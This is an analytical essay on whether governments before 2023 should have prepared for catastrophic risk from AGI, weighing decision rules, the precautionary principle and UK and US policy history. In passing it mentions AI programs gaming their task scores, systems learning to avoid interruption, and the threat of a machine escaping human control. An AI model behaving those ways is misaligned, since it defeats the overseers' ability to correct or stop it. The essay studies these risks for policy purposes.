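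Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students on their own responded 75 per cent of the time, but students with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people ignore smoke mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that leaving is acceptable.

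He thought AI would produce many warning signs but no clear signal to act, because a sceptic could always say that the latest success had turned out to be easier than it looked. People had said this about chess after 1997, with good reason, and they could say it about Go. Experts might also fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

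Yudkowsky also described a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One cited a test of common sense in which a system must work out what a word such as "it" refers to. The best systems scored 50 to 60 per cent, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80. Within months one scored about 70. The prediction still held, but Yudkowsky thought that people who hesitated to predict two years ahead could not know much about the next thirty.

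His historical examples, such as Rutherford on nuclear energy, leave out the experts who were right. But the events of 2020 and 2021 fitted his argument fairly well. GPT-3 partly met the milestones that researchers had given the White House, and a Stanford panel still gave calm advice the next year.

A government also needs an alarm less than a student in a smoky room does, because it can decide in advance what to treat as a warning. One reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that people obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood, so training might make even a fairly arbitrary milestone work as an alarm. British ministers wrote in 2021 that they took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, even though there was no general agreement that AGI was near.

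In a February 2020 article, Oren Etzioni, who had organised the 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows, listed developments that would serve as warnings. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. They included AI that chose its own learning problems, self-driving cars that drove as well as people, AI that could do all of a doctor's job, and a voice assistant that could hold a substantial conversation. Once one of these appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do.

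Etzioni gave no reason for expecting ample time. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post that reprints the article with comments, points out that several of his canaries are themselves close to human-level AI. A machine that could replace a doctor, for example, would need to be good at many different things. The post compares his advice to cutting a disease-control agency's budget until the first outbreak. His list was still better than a bare assurance that people would notice, because others could check it. But nobody had yet worked out such signs in detail, and the later *Artificial Canaries* calls its method a prototype.

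How likely a timely warning has to be depends on how much the government stands to lose by waiting. At a 2.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a loss of $10 trillion, the $500 million programme has an expected benefit of $2.1 billion. If w is the probability of a warning early enough for a later programme to work just as well, waiting gives up (1 − w) × $2.1 billion and saves at most $500 million. It is therefore the better choice only if w is greater than

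1 − (0.5 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 76 per cent.

At a 0.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, the same calculation gives about 17 per cent. An official who thought the danger was barely worth acting on could reasonably have waited in the hope of a warning. An official who took the linear average seriously would have needed good evidence that a warning would come to justify waiting, and nobody had such evidence.

Yudkowsky suggested testing people who recommend waiting by asking them for a schedule of what to start and when. The White House had arranged to monitor progress but had no such schedule.

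### Deciding without trusted probabilities

All these calculations need a value for p, and many economists doubt that anyone can supply one for events without precedent. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes wrote of matters such as the prospect of a European war, "We simply do not know." He said people cope by assuming that the future will resemble the present, by assuming that current opinion already accounts for what is coming, or by deciding that their own judgement is worthless and copying the majority. He thought all three methods were liable to collapse. An official who sided with most AI researchers because she could not judge for herself was using the third.

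Complete ignorance is rare, though. *‘We simply do not know’* discusses "bounded uncertainty", in which officials know a range but not where in it the truth lies. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should go ahead even without knowing the probabilities. For AI, if the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 20 per cent and the loss would be $10 trillion, the $500 million programme has a benefit of between $100 million and $20 billion, which could be less or more than its cost. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the lowest benefit is $1 billion, so the programme is justified across the whole range.

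When the range does not settle the matter, one possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It seems made for catastrophes, but it gives a surprising answer here. The table shows the result of each choice in billions of dollars, if the loss is $10 trillion:

| Choice | There was no danger | Planning would prevent the catastrophe | Catastrophe happens even with planning |
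|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | −0.5 | −0.5 | −10,000.5 |
| Do not plan | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

The worst outcome of planning is that the government spends $500 million trying to prevent a catastrophe and it happens anyway. That is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone, so doing nothing is the better choice under maximin. Action would clearly be the better choice under this rule only if it were certain to prevent the catastrophe, as with a perfectly enforced ban on AGI.

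Minimax regret gives the opposite answer. Under this rule, the official works out how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative, and picks the one with the smaller maximum. She plans, because she can then regret at most $500 million, rather than almost $10 trillion. But by the same rule she would choose any programme costing less than $5 trillion, however unlikely it was to work, so she can't use it to decide how much to spend.

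Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more moderate rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The official keeps a set of probabilities that she considers reasonable. She works out the expected result of each option for every probability in the set, takes the worst, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. If her set runs from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the worst case for both options is 20 per cent. The expected loss is then $2,000 billion without planning and

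0.20 × 0.99 × $10,000 billion + $0.5 billion = $1,980.5 billion

with it, so she should plan.

Under this rule she in effect accepts the most worried expert's estimate, so her decision depends heavily on which experts she includes. She must also be pessimistic about everything else. If she thinks that planning may remove anywhere between none and 1 per cent of the risk, its worst expected result is $2,000.5 billion and she should not plan. Although the rule is designed for caution, she would therefore adopt the programme if she were unsure only about the danger, but not if she were also unsure whether the programme would do any good.

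### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is plainly too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5, where maximin picks the first. Gardiner therefore used conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to say when it makes sense. His version of the precautionary principle, the general idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, applies only if:

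- nobody has reliable probabilities
- the people deciding care little about what they would give up by being careful
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threat is realistic

AI clearly met the condition about probabilities, because estimates were unstable. Researchers' forecasts of when AGI would arrive shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded, and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the danger varied with his mood.

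How much governments would give up depends on the precaution. In his paper on climate change, Gardiner argued that 2 per cent of world output was a small enough price, and quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that it would delay a doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062. By that standard, $50 million a year is trivial. A ban on advanced AI could mean giving up much more. Even Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, thought that superintelligence might greatly lengthen people's lives and that it was important not to squander its benefits. So the condition holds for research and monitoring but fails for a ban.

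Extinction is unacceptable, but Gardiner's principle also requires the careful option to guarantee a result that people can live with, which no research programme could do. The precautions that met the condition about how much people would have to give up therefore did not fully meet this one. A ban might have guaranteed safety, but few people would have accepted what they had to give up for it.

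The sceptics mainly disputed that the threat was realistic. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House in a submission that it was unclear whether a runaway malevolent AI was "a real-world possibility". He also said, in the submission, which MIRI also excerpted, that officials should avoid alarming language when nobody could quantify the risk. On Gardiner's view, a lack of numbers is part of the case for precaution, so Hagemann needed to show that the danger was far-fetched. Some scholars did argue this. The World Economic Forum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018) names Selmer Bringsjord and Drew McDermott, who held that AI could not outsmart humanity.

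David Resnik, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, suggests judging whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, analogy and precedent. The case for worry about AI was coherent enough for many researchers to take seriously, and programs had already found unintended ways to score well on their tasks. But there was no precedent for a machine permanently escaping human control. It was reasonable to call the threat realistic, though this was less obvious than for climate change, whose basic physics scientists understood. Such judgements can be wrong. *‘We simply do not know’* observes that earlier writers used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as good examples for maximin, and that these examples now look badly out of date.

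So Gardiner's principle gives some support to cheap precautions against AI and little to drastic ones. Sunstein objects that a principle this limited may be trivial, since nobody needs one to know that they should pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. That is partly true here, because expected value recommends the same cheap measures over most of the plausible range of probabilities. But the principle also provides a reply to officials like Hagemann's, who think the lack of a probability estimate justifies doing nothing.

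### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) criticises the strong form of the principle, under which governments must regulate any activity that might cause serious harm, even if nobody has shown that it will. He faults it for giving no guidance, rather than for being too cautious. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both. A government that delays a new medicine, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated.

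A rule that slowed AI research might postpone better medical diagnosis or safer cars, as Etzioni pointed out in 2016. Preparation might even make catastrophe more likely. A government that announced its concern about AGI might persuade a rival that AGI was worth racing for, and Bostrom and colleagues feared that developers racing to build superintelligence would neglect safety.

Sunstein also explained why people overlook such effects. They notice losses more than missed benefits, judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind, and ignore how likely an outcome is when it is frightening enough. All three tendencies could affect fear of AI, since nearly everyone who raised the subject in public, including the MP who questioned Jennings, could bring up *The Terminator*.

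His objection defeats the strong principle, but few defenders of precaution hold it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms from acting and from not acting are seldom equal. The declaration that governments signed at Rio in 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein considers this weaker version trivial because everyone already accepts it. But industries and governments have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, for example about asbestos.

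In the 2003 article, Sunstein also wrote that "it makes sense to expend resources to prevent a small chance of disaster", and gave terrorism as an example. He wanted officials to consider the risks on every side. For AI, that would have favoured finding out more over an early ban. Dafoe and Russell made a similar point when they compared Etzioni's appeal to AI's benefits to accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting that nuclear power stations produce cheap electricity.

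### Pascal's mugging and rival dangers

Etzioni's other objection was that the argument resembled Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of God's existence was reason enough to live as a Christian, because the alternative might be everlasting hell. Etzioni replied that there might equally be an anti-Christian god who punishes every Christian act. The threat of an infinite loss could then justify either living as a Christian or refusing to.

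Yudkowsky had earlier invented a secular version of Pascal's wager, which he called Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks for $10 and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. His victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he is telling the truth. The stranger then promises $1,000 trillion. At those odds the promise has an expected value of $1,000, so if she maximises expected value, she should hand over the $10. If she thinks the new promise is less likely, he can raise it again. Fanaticism is philosophers' term for being willing to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

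The break-even formula is open to the same abuse. If L can be as large as anyone likes, perhaps because it includes all the people who might live in future, the formula will justify action for any p above zero. Some defenders of precaution come close to accepting this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Petrenko and McArthur argue that the probability of a harm becomes almost irrelevant if the harm is great enough and scientifically plausible. Etzioni's criticism applies better to them than to most people who worried about AI.

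The usual reply is that the probability was not tiny. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on an effective altruism forum, observes that the comparison with Pascal would not apply if the chance were more than tiny. The *Response to Oren Etzioni* adds that people fasten their seatbelts against a much smaller chance of an accident that day.

The surveyed researchers' estimates differ from the mugger's promise. The mugger sets the size of the reward to suit the victim's doubts. The researchers gave probabilities without asking for money, and most of them built AI for a living. Their median answers of 2 to 5 per cent rested at least partly on arguments whose premises other people could dispute. The case for a $500 million programme also doesn't need an infinite loss, since the programme would be worth its cost at a 2.1 per cent probability of losing $10 trillion.

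Estimates of the risk from AI are imprecise, but they would have to be too high by an enormous factor for the risk to be as improbable as the threat in Pascal's mugging. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried people to study the question at length, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. An official who ignored every danger with a probability below one in a million would still have had to consider this one.

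A harder objection is that AI was not the only speculative danger. *‘We simply do not know’* imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with ordinary hazards that are very likely to do serious harm. Spending heavily on every possible catastrophe might leave nothing for the ordinary hazards. At $500 million each, 1,000 programmes would cost $500 billion.

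Governments could have compared AI with other possible catastrophes, and few would have ranked with it. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a million for asteroids and comets. Ord was more worried about AI than most researchers, but governments could have ranked the dangers with less precise estimates than they needed to set a budget, and there were few dangers to which a substantial number of specialists gave even a 1 per cent chance. The other dangers still mattered for the size of the budget, because money for AI would have competed with money for pandemics, where officials knew much better what to buy.

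The reply to the Pascal's mugging objection works for p, the probability of catastrophe, but not for r, the proportion of that risk that government action would remove. Action reduces the risk by p × r. If p is 2.1 per cent and r is 1 per cent, the reduction is about 1 in 4,800, the sort of figure that engineers who design dams and flood defences routinely deal with. If p is 0.1 per cent and r is 0.01 per cent, it is 1 in 10 million, and the comparison with the mugger is fair. No survey of specialists had established which was nearer the truth. An official could hardly have learned more without paying for some of the research and seeing whether it produced anything useful.

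## What precautionary planning was possible before 2023

Governments could prepare for AGI by funding research, but they could also prepare in several ways that needed no scientific progress. The best official argument for taking no special precautions against the danger was the National Science and Technology Council's claim in 2016 that the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. On this view, officials did not have to choose between Bostrom and his critics.

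### When the danger makes no difference

Suppose a measure costs C, brings ordinary benefits worth b, and brings further benefits worth e if the fears are justified. If b is greater than C, the measure is worth having whoever is right. If b + e is less than C, it is a waste whoever is right. An official needs an opinion about the danger only when

b < C < b + e.

The council was in effect claiming that almost no near-term measure fell into this gap.

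Before 2023, governments could have supported research on how to check what AI systems will do. In 2016, Nick Jennings, who thought general AI extremely distant, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that scientists did not know how to verify systems that keep learning, and that this called for basic research. Later that morning, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took the long-term danger seriously, asked for more research on the same question. Jennings also wanted public discussion of AI to start at once, and he praised the Warnock inquiry into IVF as a model.

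Most of the four research topics that Bostrom's institute sent to the White House also pass the test. In another submission excerpted by MIRI, Alex Kozak of X (formerly Google X) endorsed a list of problems that includes two of them, sparse human feedback and over-literal objectives. He thought working on such problems would lead to "better and safer real-world products". Inferring what people want would improve any digital assistant.

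The case for research on interruption is weaker, since a program that has no model of its off switch won't act to protect it. But even a simple learning system can learn to avoid interruption. If operators often stop a robot when it works outdoors, it may learn to stay inside. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford were already working on this problem in 2016.

The claim is weaker for budgets. Suppose the first £5 million a year spent on safety research prevents enough ordinary faults to pay for itself, and the next £15 million does not. A sceptic and someone who feared a catastrophe would both fund the research, but the sceptic would stop at £5 million, while the other might spend the full £20 million.

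It also does less well on how to organise regulation. In 2018 the UK government agreed with the Lords committee that existing regulators, each responsible for one sector, were best placed to deal with AI. This is sensible if AI consists of separate tools for medicine, finance and transport, but AGI would span every sector, so no single regulator would be responsible for it. By 2021 ministers accepted that some problems might fall between regulators' remits.

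Cotton-Barratt advised making rules robust to much stronger systems. Richard Moyes, the weapons campaigner who gave evidence beside him, supplied a good example of why this matters. The laws of war require commanders to judge whether each "attack" is proportionate. If a weapon can search a wide area for a long time, a commander may come to treat dozens of strikes as one attack and make only one judgement. A rule that works for today's missile could therefore become much more permissive as AI improves, even if its wording stays the same.

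Cotton-Barratt suggested that a ban on machines deciding to kill might be "a natural stopping point", though he wasn't sure. The British government had told a UN meeting in November 2015 that it saw no need for new rules, a position that was easier to defend if AI was going to improve slowly.

Bostrom and colleagues thought that governing superintelligence would differ "in many respects" from governing near-term AI. This doesn't directly contradict the White House's position, because they were describing a world already approaching superintelligence. Their advice that policymakers practise on existing problems of international cooperation even supports it. But they also wanted international bodies to work through hypothetical problems, which few governments would bother to do if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

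### Five measures

The White House's claim is easiest to judge one measure at a time. The costs below are rough estimates and assume a specialist costs a government about £100,000 a year.

| Measure | Worth having if the sceptics were right? | Rough cost | Done by the end of 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI capabilities | Yes, since governments buy and regulate AI | £2 million a year for 20 analysts | In part |
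| Hiring technical staff | Yes, for the same reason | £3 million a year for 30 people | In part, mostly for other purposes |
| Funding research on safety and control | Mostly | £7 million for a centre training doctoral students | Yes for ordinary safety; very little for AI more capable than people |
| An entry in the national risk register, with a contingency plan | Only in part | Under £1 million a year | No public example |
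| Compulsory reporting by large developers | In part | Small for governments; staff time and some loss of secrecy for a few companies | No |

Tracking AI progress had the best official support, because the White House recommended it. It was also plainly feasible, as the American standards agency NIST had been testing companies' face-recognition programs since the early 2000s. British ministers promised in 2021 to monitor it in a "more precise and timely" way. But no government published regular reports on the milestones that researchers had suggested to the White House.

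*Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) urged the British government to bring in more people who understood AI. The Competition and Markets Authority had already shown that this was possible. According to Computer Weekly, it was building a team of data scientists, computer experts and economists to keep up with companies' use of algorithms. The agency's job was to protect competition, but people with those skills could also have explained to ministers what GPT-3 meant.

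Bostrom's institute, the AAAI and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI had all asked the White House for safety research. The Obama administration's research plan, published alongside its 2016 report, listed long-term safety as a subject, including AI that rewrites its own software. The plan set priorities but no budgets. When the White House asked for comments on an updated plan in March 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022) supported all eight aims and suggested changes to seven.

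The estimate of £7 million comes from a British investment of £117 million in 16 doctoral centres. Some public money did fund research on superintelligence. The European Research Council helped to pay for Bostrom and colleagues' paper on governing it, though through a grant to academics rather than a government programme.

Britain's 2015 risk register listed emergencies that the government should be ready for over the next five years. Even over so short a period, AI catastrophe would have qualified on the sceptical field's own figures. The median researcher in 2016 gave human-level AI a 1 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and, if it did, an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. Together these imply a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe over ten years, or about 1 in 4,000 over five, which falls within the register's lowest band of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000.

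A contingency plan could have settled who would assess a warning, whom to call at the companies and which legal powers ministers had to shut down a system. Much of this work would have been wasted if the sceptics were right, so the case for it depended on whether they were, which the White House thought was true of almost no measures. A plan would also have been among the cheapest measures. Calls for one seem to have been rarer than calls for research. Tech Monitor reported that even in August 2023 the MP Darren Jones complained that the new edition of the register "barely mentioned" AI.

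In 2016 the White House had asked companies to keep the government informed voluntarily. The case for requiring them to do so grew stronger as universities fell behind in computing power. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, told a British review of computing that private laboratories had built every AI system to set a record for computing power since 2016. A government that relied on academic contacts would therefore have learned about the largest systems only when the companies chose to tell it. In *Future of compute review*, other specialists told the same inquiry that the government should manage the risks of such systems proactively. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) called the inquiry's result a missed opportunity.

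Requiring companies to report that they were training a very large model would not have needed a new kind of bureaucracy. From January 2022, British law required companies to notify the government of certain takeovers of AI firms, though it did not require them to report such training.

### Two British plans that faded

The commission proposed by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee could have taken on several of these tasks. The committee wanted lawyers, philosophers, companies and members of the public on it as well as computer scientists. It quoted the head of Nesta, who had complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The Alan Turing Institute, which was to host the commission, wrote to welcome the idea nine days after the committee published it.

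Ministers replied on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. A UK Parliament report from May 2018 summarises their answer that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already doing such work. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records a similar reply to an MP who asked whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain.

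But the academies' joint project was about the governance of data, and its June 2017 report didn't deal with algorithms in general, let alone AGI. The Royal Society (2017) had a separate project on machine learning, which looked only 5 to 10 years ahead. Neither project was designed for the decades in which most researchers expected human-level AI.

The government then put £9 million into a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which met part of the committee's request. The centre was to review how Britain governed data and AI and to advise ministers on the safe and ethical use of both. MPs wanted it to report to Parliament every year. Ministers promised to give it a basis in law but never did. They also didn't give it the job of advising on limits to AI's progress, which the committee had wanted its commission to do.

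Ministers made a more direct commitment in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, promising to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", review the government's technical expertise, and work with defence officials and leading researchers to prevent catastrophe. Researchers worried about AI risks had been asking for similar measures.

The UK government's first progress report, *National AI Strategy: AI Action Plan* (2022), followed ten months later. It covers dozens of projects, including an online directory of AI companies and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, but mentions neither the long-term assessment nor the work on catastrophic risks. Officials may have done some of this work in secret, since part of it concerned national security. But the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the taskforce that ministers launched in 2023 as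 the first state body anywhere dedicated to the safety of advanced AI.

Scepticism about AGI may not explain this. Robotics was a popular cause with obvious economic benefits, yet the government never set up the robotics leadership council that a minister had promised in March 2015. When MPs asked why, it answered that "things have moved on since then". Promises about any technology were easy to drop if they had no deadline or named official.

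### Asteroids

Governments sometimes plan for disasters that will probably not happen in anyone's lifetime. In 1998 NASA, at the urging of Congress, set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal by about 2011, and for most of that time the search cost only around $4 million a year. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to asteroids at least 140 metres wide, with a 2020 deadline that NASA missed by a wide margin. The yearly budget had reached $40 million by 2014 and about $150 million by 2019. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

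In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council issued a report on AI that recommended monitoring but set no thresholds for action. In December, it issued a national strategy for asteroids, which called for better detection, ways to deflect them, emergency procedures and agreed thresholds for action. Yet Toby Ord later estimated that AI was far more likely than asteroids to cause an existential catastrophe.

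The difference in treatment was partly rational, because asteroid risk can be measured and Congress could see what its spending achieved. Astronomers can estimate from craters and telescope surveys how many large asteroids there are, and can calculate the path of each one they find. Ord puts the chance of being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but 1 in 120,000 in the next, largely because astronomers have found about 95 per cent of them and none of those is on course to hit Earth.

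Nobody could have offered Congress anything similar for AI. There was no list of dangerous systems to complete, and solving one of the Future of Humanity Institute's problems would not have reduced the risk by any known amount. Companies and rival governments may also change their behaviour in response to an AI policy, whereas tracking an asteroid does not change its course. The asteroid programme is good evidence that a democracy will pay to prepare for a very unlikely catastrophe, but it gives little reason to think the same money would have bought as much safety from AI.

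### Pandemics

Pandemic planning is a closer comparison, because planners did not know which disease would come next or when. But they could draw on the record of three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century. In November 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another, and Congress provided $3.8 billion the following month. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register and spent £424 million on the antiviral drug Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013.

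In October 2016, the month of the White House and Commons reports on AI, British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient. In its 2017 risk register, the government considered new infectious diseases separately from influenza and suggested that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and the official inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

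Officials who misjudged a familiar kind of danger might not have done better with AGI, and an entry in a register can do harm if a wrong number reassures people. But some preparation for one threat did help against another. By 2017, American government scientists had learned to stabilise a key protein of an earlier coronavirus, and vaccine makers used the same technique against Covid-19. Drugs stockpiled for one disease were much less useful against another. For AI, this is a reason to favour training people and doing basic research over making detailed plans for a particular kind of machine.

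The comparison with pandemics has limits here too. Societies have recovered from every pandemic so far, and viruses do not plan, as an advanced AI might. Governments also knew from experience that vaccines, surveillance and isolation work, but they had no experience of controlling a machine more capable than people.

### The case against planning early

Ignorance about future AI was the most serious practical objection to early planning. Rob Buckingham told MPs in 2016 that they should regulate once they had "more information about what the issues are". Early research had mixed results. Work in 2017 on training AI from human judgements, related to the institute's topic of sparse feedback, led to the method behind InstructGPT five years later, but MIRI's leaders decided in December 2020 that a research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A government would probably have funded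 failures as well as successes, as it does in other sciences. Ignorance is a much stronger objection to detailed rules, which can lock in a mistake, than to research or hiring.

Early planning might also have taken attention from people whom AI was already harming. It would have needed little money. Britain invested £2.3 billion in AI between 2014 and 2022, nearly £300 million a year, so a £2 million tracking team would have taken less than 1 per cent of annual investment. Specialists and ministers' time were scarcer, and a good engineer studying AGI could not check welfare software for bias at the same time. Still, the British progress report of 2022 lists several projects on ethics and fairness and none on catastrophe, so there was little sign that work on catastrophic risks was displacing work on current harms.

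TechUK, a trade association, warned MPs that regulating too early might stifle innovation. Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because large firms can afford lawyers more easily than small ones. There is evidence of this kind of effect from data protection. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the market among those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated.

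A reporting rule could have avoided most of this by applying only to training runs at least as large as GPT-3's, which hardly any small company could afford in 2020. But as computing became cheaper, the threshold would have covered more firms unless officials kept raising it. Requiring a licence to train large models would have been riskier, since established companies could have lobbied for terms that kept others out. The objection was therefore a reason for governments to require reports before they required licences.

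The hardest objection to answer is that taking AGI seriously might have made people race to build it. This had already happened once in the private sector, where worry about superintelligence helped persuade the founders of OpenAI to start it in 2015. Within five years, OpenAI had built GPT-3 and encouraged others to build larger models. Governments also wanted to lead in AI. British ministers published a strategy that included both a promise to guard against catastrophe and a plan to make the country an AI "superpower".

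Governments were already competing over AI. In July 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in it by 2030, and AlphaGo's victories and the hope of economic and military gains probably did far more to prompt the plan than any warning about extinction. Hiring a few dozen analysts and funding some research would have added little to this competition, while a president declaring AGI a matter of national survival might have added a great deal. The risk of a race was therefore a much stronger reason to avoid dramatic announcements than to avoid quiet preparation.

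## What later events show about the earlier judgement

By December 2026, AI had done things that most researchers in 2016 thought were decades away, and no catastrophe had followed. Both facts make it harder to judge the earlier officials fairly, because the progress makes them look shortsighted and the absence of a catastrophe makes them look wise.

### How outcomes distort judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment in which Israeli students read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won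 gave it 57 per cent. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkas had won gave that result 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those not told the result.

The students also reinterpreted the evidence, with those who thought the British had won giving more weight to the caution British officers had learned from early defeats. Across several stories, knowing the outcome raised people's estimates of its probability by an average of 11 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the increase was still 9 points.

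FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat this work, of which two failed and one, with 890 people, succeeded. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the danger of hindsight is easy to recognise in the AI debate. GPT-3 now looks like an obvious warning, but in 2020 it competed for officials' attention with years of broken promises about self-driving cars. *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's retrospective on his research, gives the example of Admiral Kimmel, whom Americans blamed for missing signs of the attack on Pearl Harbor buried among irrelevant reports.

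Outcome bias is a separate mistake, which people can make even when they know the true odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

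*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. Even people who said the outcome should not count gave the doctor a lower rating when the patient died.

Imagining different outcomes can help guard against both biases. If AI progress had stalled in 2017, the White House's flat statement that general AI was at least decades away would now look shrewd, even though it went further than the surveys supported. The covering letter's "very unlikely" within 20 years was a fair summary of the surveys, but it would look foolish if general AI had arrived in 2024.

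### What outcomes can still teach

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes useful evidence about a decision. If nobody knows what information a decision-maker had, a bad result is a hint that she overlooked something. Such hints matter little for the official AI reports, because the White House and Parliament published them, along with much of what their witnesses said. Outcomes also help people estimate the odds when they face similar decisions later.

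Suppose one group of experts gives an event a 1 per cent chance and another group gives it 15 per cent. If the event happens, it favours the second group by 15 to 1. Suppose also that an official had good reasons beforehand to think it nine times as likely that the first group was the better guide. Her own estimate would have been

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 per cent.

After the event, her odds in favour of the first group change from 9 to 1 to 9 to 15, so her trust in it falls from 90 to 37.5 per cent. If the two groups make the same forecasts about a similar event, her estimate should now be

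0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 15 ≈ 9.8 per cent.

Her earlier estimate was still reasonable, because unlikely things sometimes happen. She would be unreasonable only if she went on trusting the first group as much as before. If the event had not happened, she would have learned little, because both groups had expected it not to happen. The odds in favour of the first group would have risen only from 9:1 to about 10.5:1.

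People often choose which events to count by how surprising they were. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, experts put the chance of AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad at nearly four times the superforecasters' figure, yet the two groups did about equally well overall. Several surprises may also have the same cause. If language models turn out to be unexpectedly good at mathematics, they will beat the forecasts on many mathematical tests, and an official who counted each test as separate evidence would lose trust in the forecasters too quickly.

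### Timing: surprises in both directions

The surveys asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks. Some of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened:

| Task | Date by which researchers gave it even odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 (2016 survey) | Not yet in late 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 (2016 survey) | By 2023 |
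| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | About 2050 (2016 survey) | 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2050 (2023 survey) | 2026 |

The Putnam result came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best human entrant had scored 90. The open problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved it in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. As late as December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers put this kind of success at about 2054.

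These examples include the researchers' least accurate forecasts, so they exaggerate how badly researchers forecast in general. The researchers predicted much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, were fairly close on essays and were too optimistic about laundry.

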